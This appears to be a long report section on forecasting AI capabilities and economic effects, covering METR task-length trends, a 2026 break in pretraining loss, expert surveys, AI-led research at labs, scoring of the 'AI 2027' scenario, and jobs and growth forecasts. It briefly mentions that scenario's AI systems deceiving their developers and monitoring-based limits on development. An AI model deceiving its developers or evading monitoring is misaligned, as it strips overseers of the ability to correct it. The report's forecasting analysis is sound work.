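*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known trend. METR's researchers paid skilled people to do software tasks, timed them, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. METR calls the time at which the curve crosses 50% the model's "time horizon". "Task length" is a clearer name, because the figure measures how difficult the work is rather than how far ahead a forecast looks.

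METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task length of two hours is the time a new hire with no background knowledge would need, not the time the model works, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a program has to be able to check the answer.

In March 2025 METR reported that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The table starts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025 with a task length of 60 minutes. It projects task length in minutes at two doubling times and compares the results with METR's later estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

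| Model | Released | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 | 80 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 102 | 153 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 | 284 | 320 (170–729) |

After nine months, the seven-month trend's forecast was too low by about half, and Claude Opus 4.5 arrived nearly eight months earlier than that trend predicted. The four-month trend did much better but is easy to prefer in hindsight. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Claude Sonnet 3.7 runs from 32 to 106 minutes.

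METR currently estimates that the length of tasks AI models can manage has doubled every 196 days over the whole record, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. For a model that could manage five-hour tasks, extending these trends would predict successors that could manage tasks of 18, 35 or 86 hours a year later. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%.

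For a while, progress outpaced even the fastest of these rates. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, revised a month-old forecast in early 2026 because agents had improved faster than expected, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. The longest measured task length had risen from about five hours to twelve in ten weeks, whereas doubling every 89 days would have brought it to less than nine.

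Uncertainty about how long tasks take people has little effect on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

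The bigger difficulty is that METR had run out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its estimates of how long a task models could complete were unreliable above 16 hours. That spring the newsletter Understanding AI had assumed that this length would keep doubling every six or seven months, and expected models to complete week-long tasks (40 hours of work) in 2027. If it doubled every 89 days, they would have done so by July 2026. METR's old test could not have shown which projection was right. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker where the work needed judgement.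 METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

Benchmarks with a maximum score are harder to extrapolate than task length. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fitted S-curves to scores, either directly against release date and training compute or through a general measure of ability. It forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the start of 2026. The best published score was then about 81%. The six-point miss is small, but scores near the maximum leave little room for a large one. Scores can also overstate how useful an agent is. In one check described in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

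### Pretraining loss and the break of 2026

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the calculation:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

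A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Loss is the logarithmic score that Catt used, so some of it comes from uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. Nobody knows how close the best models are to the lowest possible loss.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about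 17% a year after it.

This looks like a structural break, though the steep trend is based on only the few models since February, and people who have studied it closely interpret it differently. If it is one, a forecaster who dated it correctly would now discard most of the earlier data.

The fall in loss in 2026 may be a one-off recovery. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI's figures fit this fairly well. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025. Part of the 2026 fall therefore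 only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

The break in the curve may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can change the loss without any change in the model. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

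A third possibility is that AI systems are now improving the methods that train their successors. If so, the steep fall should continue or steepen. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow towards the old rate once the backlog is used up. If the sample caused the break, it should disappear when someone measures the same models on different text. Another company's record would also help distinguish these explanations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve twelve days after OpenAI's appeared, but differences in data and tokens make the two hard to compare.

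Even a real break in loss need not mean a break in what models can do. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The loss curve therefore did not show the largest capability jump of 2024 and 2025. The reverse may now be happening, with a break in loss but no matching break in capability indices. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. They call this explanation a hypothesis.

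### Tournaments and surveys

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on particular risks. The forecasts included how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three benchmarks, in mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). They also included when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

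| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9% | 21% |
| MMLU | 7% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20% | 44% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. One wave of better models caused all four misses, so they are not independent. The participants expected faster progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology. Superforecasters do well on most subjects by staying close to base rates, but in 2022 AI had no base rate for the kind of progress that followed.

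AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. It asked them when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when machines could do every job.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
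| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for every task hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. None of these dates can be scored yet. But a job consists of tasks, so the dates in the two columns should be close together, and in 2023 they were 69 years apart. The answers depend too heavily on the wording of the question to be precise estimates.

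Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the researchers expected that by 2026 AI would be able to write a high-school essay that would get good marks, and chatbots could do so by early 2023.

The largest recorded miss is in mathematics. The 2023 survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The median answer was 27 years, or 2050. This was the most distant milestone in the survey, later than wiring a house. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem, followed in November and was also made with AI. On 4 December OpenAI published an AI disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The milestone was reached three years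 after the survey, 24 years earlier than the median forecast.

Few mathematicians predicted a date for such proofs. Terence Tao came closest to a usable forecast. He wrote in 2023 that the AI of 2026, if used properly, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research." His forecast was far more accurate than the survey median, though it was still too cautious.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists and economists, who regularly answer new questions. In its first results, from late 2025, the panel gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance to AI remaining a useful assistant. It also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year, so the panel would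 have given the event little chance of happening by the end of 2026. A 60% forecast that comes true early is not a bad forecast by itself, but this is the latest in a run of errors in the same direction, which is harder to attribute to luck.

### Does AI now speed up its own development?

A trend measured while people did all the research may not continue once AI does part of it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave opposite accounts of this in autumn 2026.

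Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate was based partly on Claude's own ratings. Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building new models was a major factor in recent gains.

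The two reports disagree less than they appear to. If people still lead 74% of the work and do it no faster than before, the AI-led part can raise total output by at most 35% (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). Any larger increase has to come from AI helping with the work that people lead, and neither figure measures that help.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the overall speed-up using internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. That would mean AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of between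 1.5 and 2. People close to the subject had expected less. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The doubling might have another cause. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on a public capability index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed only once, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. Data from Epoch AI, which compiles the index, are consistent with the part of this argument about 2024. Three of its four measures of capability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, did not.

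A direct experiment would compare researchers working with and without AI. METR (2026) attempted one with software developers and judged the data unreliable, largely because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The developers who refuse are probably those AI helps most, so the experiment would understate how much AI helps.

Forecasters are already extrapolating from Anthropic's figure. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and to have nearly automated it by the end of that year. Two data points can't support this forecast because they don't determine where an S-curve levels off. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach 90% by early 2027, but a curve with a ceiling of 40% fits the same two points. In February 2026, METR's Thomas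 Kwa used a simple eight-parameter model to estimate that AI research would be 99% automated around 2032.

### Scoring "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional leading company and, unusually, gives numbers that others can check.

| Date in the scenario | Prediction | What happened |
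|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified | About 75% by August 2025 |
| Early 2026 | AI makes the leader's progress on algorithms 50% faster | Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but in September 2026 |
| Late 2026 | The latest AI doubles that progress | METR found about 2 times at Anthropic in October 2026, mostly due to AI |
| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human programmers at every coding task | Not yet due |

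A self-assessment of the scenario's predictions for 2025 found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By late 2026, progress had largely caught up. Mowshowitz reads METR's finding as putting progress several months ahead of the scenario, but the scenario's figures cover algorithms alone and METR's cover capability as a whole, so it is safer to say that progress is roughly on schedule.

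That is a good result at a lead time of 18 months, and much better than the 2023 survey's over three years. It doesn't show that the rest of the scenario will come true, because the most dramatic events, including AI systems that deceive their developers, are all set after the end of 2026. Also, people check this scenario partly because it has held up, while others from the same period that predicted a plateau have dropped out of the discussion.

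### Which features of predictable domains hold here

AI lacks the slow turnover that makes population predictable. A leading model is out of date within months, and AI has no equivalent of a generation already born from which to project future abilities. The closest thing is the supply of chips and data centres, which take years to build, so forecasters can say more about how much computing power companies will have in two years than about what they will do with it.

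The record of AI progress is short. Data on task lengths go back to 2019 and OpenAI's loss data to 2022, whereas Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes for solar modules. The speed of progress has also been unstable. Reasoning models changed it once, and it may have changed again in 2026. Averaging many benchmarks into an index removes some noise, but one new training method can raise scores on nearly all of them at once, so the largest errors don't cancel.

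If AI contributes a constant share of research, progress will be faster but just as regular, as it was with solar costs. If each model contributes more than the one before, growth will exceed any exponential fitted to the past until something else, such as limited computing power or the time experiments take, holds it back. METR reported no such bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

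People may also react to the forecast itself. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data so that companies could agree on limits and stay within them until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports such shared measures, though not loss on its own. If companies adopt these limits, anyone extending the loss trend to 2028 will also have to predict whether companies keep to them.

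## The social effects of AI: what can be forecast, and how far

Forecasting AI's effects on society involves predicting whether AI systems will become able to do some kind of work, whether firms and people will use them for it, and whether that use will raise output per worker. It also involves predicting whether employers will then hire fewer people or change what they pay, and how voters and governments will react. Forecasters have tried to predict something similar to each of these steps before, and their record gives a rough idea of the error to expect.

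| Step | Closest earlier case | Error to expect | Where the likeness may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Technology costs | Months, if someone extends a trend for a year or two | AI now helps to develop AI |
| Use by firms and people | Technology adoption | Small for a year or so, but the ceiling is unknown | Most offices already have the computers they need |
| Output per worker | Economic growth | A little over a point either way on a five-year average | Past records contain few jumps to much faster growth |
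| Jobs and wages | Population for the number of workers, recessions for layoffs | Small for the number of workers, large for the date of layoffs | Employers may stop hiring young people without laying anyone off |
| Politics and law | Elections | Small for vote shares, large for close contests | A new law has no fixed date, and forecasts can prompt one |

### How uncertainty builds up along the chain

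Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much AI will raise output per worker over the next five years, and multiplies four guesses:

gain = share of work AI can do × share of that work where firms use it × time saved × share of saved time that becomes output

All the numbers here are invented. An error factor of 1.5 means that about two-thirds of the time the true value lies between the guess divided by 1.5 and the guess multiplied by 1.5.

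| | Central guess | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do | 50% | 1.3 |
| Share of that work where firms use it | 40% | 1.5 |
| Time saved where they use it | 30% | 1.5 |
| Share of saved time that becomes output | 50% | 2 |

The central forecast is a gain of 3%. If the four errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up, and the combined error factor is about 2.6. The two-thirds range for the gain is then 1.2% to 7.7%. If all four errors went the same way, the factor would be 5.9 and the range 0.5% to 18%. That could happen if more capable AI is also more widely used and saves more time.

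Knowing exactly what AI will be able to do would hardly narrow the range, which would still be 1.2% to 7.4%. Knowing how much of the saved time becomes output would narrow it to 1.6% to 5.6%.

The number of jobs is harder still. If prices fall in line with costs, and customers buy e% more for each 1% fall in price, then

change in jobs ≈ (e − 1) × gain

With a gain of 7.7%, jobs fall by 3.8% if e is 0.5 and rise by 3.8% if e is 1.5. A forecaster who has a reasonable idea of what AI can do but doesn't know e can't tell whether AI will create or destroy jobs.

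### Adoption: good forecasts for six months

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. A quarter now use it, and 28.2% expect to within six months, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs report.

Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error of no more than 2 percentage points after six months, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, over 20% of businesses expected to use AI, and just over 21% did so by the second quarter of 2026. Since 18% used it at the end of 2025, a forecast of no change would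 have been about three points too low.

An error of two percentage points matters less now than it did at the start of 2025, when about 9% of firms planned to use AI. Firms have also erred in both directions. Highfill and Samuels found in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and recently close to expectations.

Estimates of AI adoption depend on how it is measured. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. Anyone who extends a trend across that date will mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in behaviour. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees, because large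 firms adopt more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 41% of individuals surveyed at about the same time used generative AI for work.

The polling firm Gallup asks employees how often they use AI. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that 10% used it daily in August 2025, and Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports 13% for February 2026. Gallup found that 16% did in August 2026. Adding three points every half year gives a forecast of 22% for August 2027, and extending the yearly growth of 60% gives 26%. For August 2030, the same two methods give 40% and 105%. Both methods are usable for one year, but we cannot tell from the three figures where daily use will level off.

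### Output: more code, fewer extra products

AI has probably changed work most in software, so software offers the best evidence of how much extra activity turns into output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

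| Measure | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Released versions of software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with two equally important stages,

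output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both stages start at 1. Raising code to 2.8 (an increase of 180%) raises output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if AI also made review 50% more productive, output would rise by 80%. A modest improvement at the human stage can therefore matter more than any further improvement in writing code.

The gains shrink again when products reach customers. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use within three months of launch. They cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, so it may miss some of the benefit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds a similar rise in public coding activity but also cannot establish how much more usable software exists.

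The evidence is weaker for the whole economy. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), the main white-collar industries, which produce over 40% of US output, kept growing for three years while they cut staff. Their output per worker must have risen, but that doesn't show that AI was the cause. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found stronger output where workers reported using more AI, but they describe the link as not causal. The link did not appear when they used a survey of firms instead.

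### Jobs: a gap measured from a trend

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005 to 2019 trend implies. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, put the actual number at about 31.9 million and the trend at about 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups conclude that employers have stopped hiring rather than laid people off.

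The gap is measured against a forecast that the earlier trend would continue, so its size depends on which trend is used. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, used growth from 2015 to 2019 instead and found about 3 million missing jobs, or about 8% below trend. That implies a trend of 37.5 million jobs, so the two estimates probably don't count exactly the same jobs either. The gap of 1.5 million would disappear if growth after 2019 had naturally been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower than before.

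The two groups mention that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the gap. Comparisons between industries are more informative, because interest rates and the pandemic affected most of them. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job adverts for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the wider economy.

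Studies disagree about whether AI caused the recent fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in these occupations, relative to other occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. If AI were replacing young workers, the fall should be larger at those firms. Brookings describes a study in which job adverts fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that year.

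Layoffs are easier to count but have been less useful to forecasters. Companies have blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts since May 2023, but for only about 1,200 in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Meanwhile, building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace one worker in 11, and thinks companies will wait for a recession to make the cuts (Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That is a reasonable theory, since firms have done this with earlier automation. But it makes the timing of the layoffs depend on a recession, which forecasters almost never foresee a year ahead. It also makes the forecast hard to refute, because a year without layoffs can be explained by the lack of a recession. In 2025 Dario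 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a forecast that is easier to check, suggesting that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years.

### Where the economic forecasts part

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is at the low end of the published forecasts, with a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI takes over by the average cost saving on them. AI could affect roughly 20% of tasks, and he expects firms to find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, which is 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that by an average saving of about 14.4% gives the 0.66%.

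Estimates of AI's effect on productivity depend heavily on the inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024) assumed that AI could profitably do more tasks, and estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. If AI took over 40% of tasks at half the cost, the same method of multiplying the share of tasks by the cost saving would give a 20% gain over ten years, though this shortcut is accurate only for small changes.

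At the other end, some economists think growth could become many times faster. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. If AI can do both production and research, more output pays for more AI, which produces more ideas and more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) put the chance of such "explosive growth" by 2100 at about 50% if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

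Acemoglu and the economists who expect explosive growth mostly disagree about whether some essential work will remain scarce. In the two-stage software model, output has a ceiling as long as people do the reviewing, but the ceiling disappears if AI can do that too. The evidence from software so far fits a ceiling, but it comes from tools that left review to people, so we can't use it to predict what happens when AI does the reviewing.

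The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's effects to take decades, as those of electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and because people will be cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. They assume that people will continue to set the pace of AI adoption, which is disputed. If AI systems can reorganise the work themselves, or new firms can start without the old habits, adoption could be faster than these precedents suggest. Daily use of AI at work has doubled since mid-2025, but that doesn't measure how far employers have reorganised.

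### What the surveyed forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists, people who work on AI and superforecasters to forecast US output growth, both overall and in scenarios where AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

| Average yearly growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
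|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Economists put a 39% chance on slow AI progress with economic growth of 2.0%, 47% on moderate progress with 2.6%, and 14% on rapid progress with 3.3%. The weighted average is 2.5%, close to the recent growth rate of 2.4%, even though they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Their main reason for not forecasting faster growth was doubt that AI would spread quickly, and they also cited an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

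Karger and colleagues then broke down the uncertainty in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI made up 16.1% of it, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress made up 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mainly disagree about AI itself.

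The result is less convincing for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. If two economists agree about 2030 but one expects much faster AI progress afterwards, the method counts this as a disagreement about economics. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have biased the answers towards them. Only 3% of the experts invited completed it.

AI progress may also have overtaken the scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In early 2026, METR had already measured a task length of about 12 hours, though on tasks that were tidier than real jobs. A similar panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher chance than Karger's economists did, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

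Growth statistics will take a long time to settle these disputes. CBO's interval for a single year implies a typical surprise of about two points. To detect a change in average growth at two standard errors, a researcher who knows the old average exactly needs

years of data = (2 × 2 ÷ change in growth)²

| Change in yearly growth | Example | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu | About 3,300 |
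| 0.5 points | Aghion and Bunel, low estimate | 64 |
| 1.3 points | Economists' rapid scenario compared with their slow one | 9 |
| 28 points | Growth of 30% a year | 1 |

National statistics can quickly refute only the most dramatic forecasts. Studies that compare firms or workers with and without AI will test the others sooner.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) attributes part of the fall in office jobs to companies that cut costs in anticipation of gains from AI. If so, the forecast that AI will reduce office work is partly self-fulfilling, and some of the 1.5 million missing jobs reflect managers' beliefs about AI more than its actual abilities.

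Other reactions make the forecast less likely to come true. Fortune (2026) reported that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training because its founders expect AI to displace workers. If the training succeeds, fewer people will lose their livelihoods than forecast.

Governments may have a larger effect on the pace of AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the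 SAFE AI Act, would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

Suppose a forecaster thinks some harmful development has a 40% chance of happening by 2030 without a new law and a 15% chance with one, and that the law has a 30% chance of passing. The overall chance is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 15%, or 32.5%. If publishing this figure alarms Congress and raises the law's chance to 60%, the overall chance falls to 25% and the published figure is wrong. Publishing the 40%, 15% and 30% estimates separately solves much of this problem, because the first two stay valid whatever Congress does.

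A forecast of unemployment in 2040 includes a guess about how governments will respond to unemployment in the 2030s, and policy forecasts are uncertain too. Economists in Karger's survey gave a federal programme to speed up AI research a 15% chance of passing by the end of 2026, and a universal basic income a chance of less than 1%. Many respondents thought that rapid AI progress would make large welfare programmes more likely.

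### What to ask at 1, 5 and 20 years

| Years ahead | Questions worth asking | How to answer them | Questions that nobody can answer well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many firms and employees will use AI? How long a task can AI complete? | Extend the recent trend and compare it with firms' own plans | Will there be a wave of layoffs? |
| 5 | Which kinds of work will AI change most? How fast will the economy grow on average? | Give a range, with separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress | In which year will AI match people at a given job? |
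| 20 | How many people of working age will there be? Which countries will probably adopt new AI first? | Use age structure and past adoption, and state what the answer assumes | What will average income or unemployment be? |

A single figure is good enough when forecasting the share of firms that will use AI in six months, since the usual error is about two percentage points. Beyond a year, it is better to give a range based on the errors of past forecasts of the same kind. The experts who forecast energy costs gave ranges that were too narrow, and survey answers can be close together because everyone has read the same things. When a range runs from large losses to large gains, as the range for jobs did in the invented example, its midpoint is misleading, and it is better to give the probability of each outcome that would change a decision.

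Forecasters should decide in advance what would count as a break in the trend, because almost any surprise looks like one afterwards. For adoption, a good sign of a break would be firms exceeding their own six-month forecasts by several percentage points two or three times in a row. For output, a good sign would be software releases starting to rise as fast as the amount of code written, which would mean that the stages done by people no longer hold production back. For jobs, it would be employment falling clearly more at firms that use AI than at similar firms that don't, especially if the losses reach experienced workers.

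Economic growth will probably be a late sign of AI's effects. CBO's two-thirds range for growth in 2026 tops out at 3.9%, so growth should exceed that about one time in six. If the same range held every year and the years were independent, two such years in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. A rebound from a recession could also produce two such years, so they would be evidence of AI's effects only if the economy wasn't shrinking just before them.
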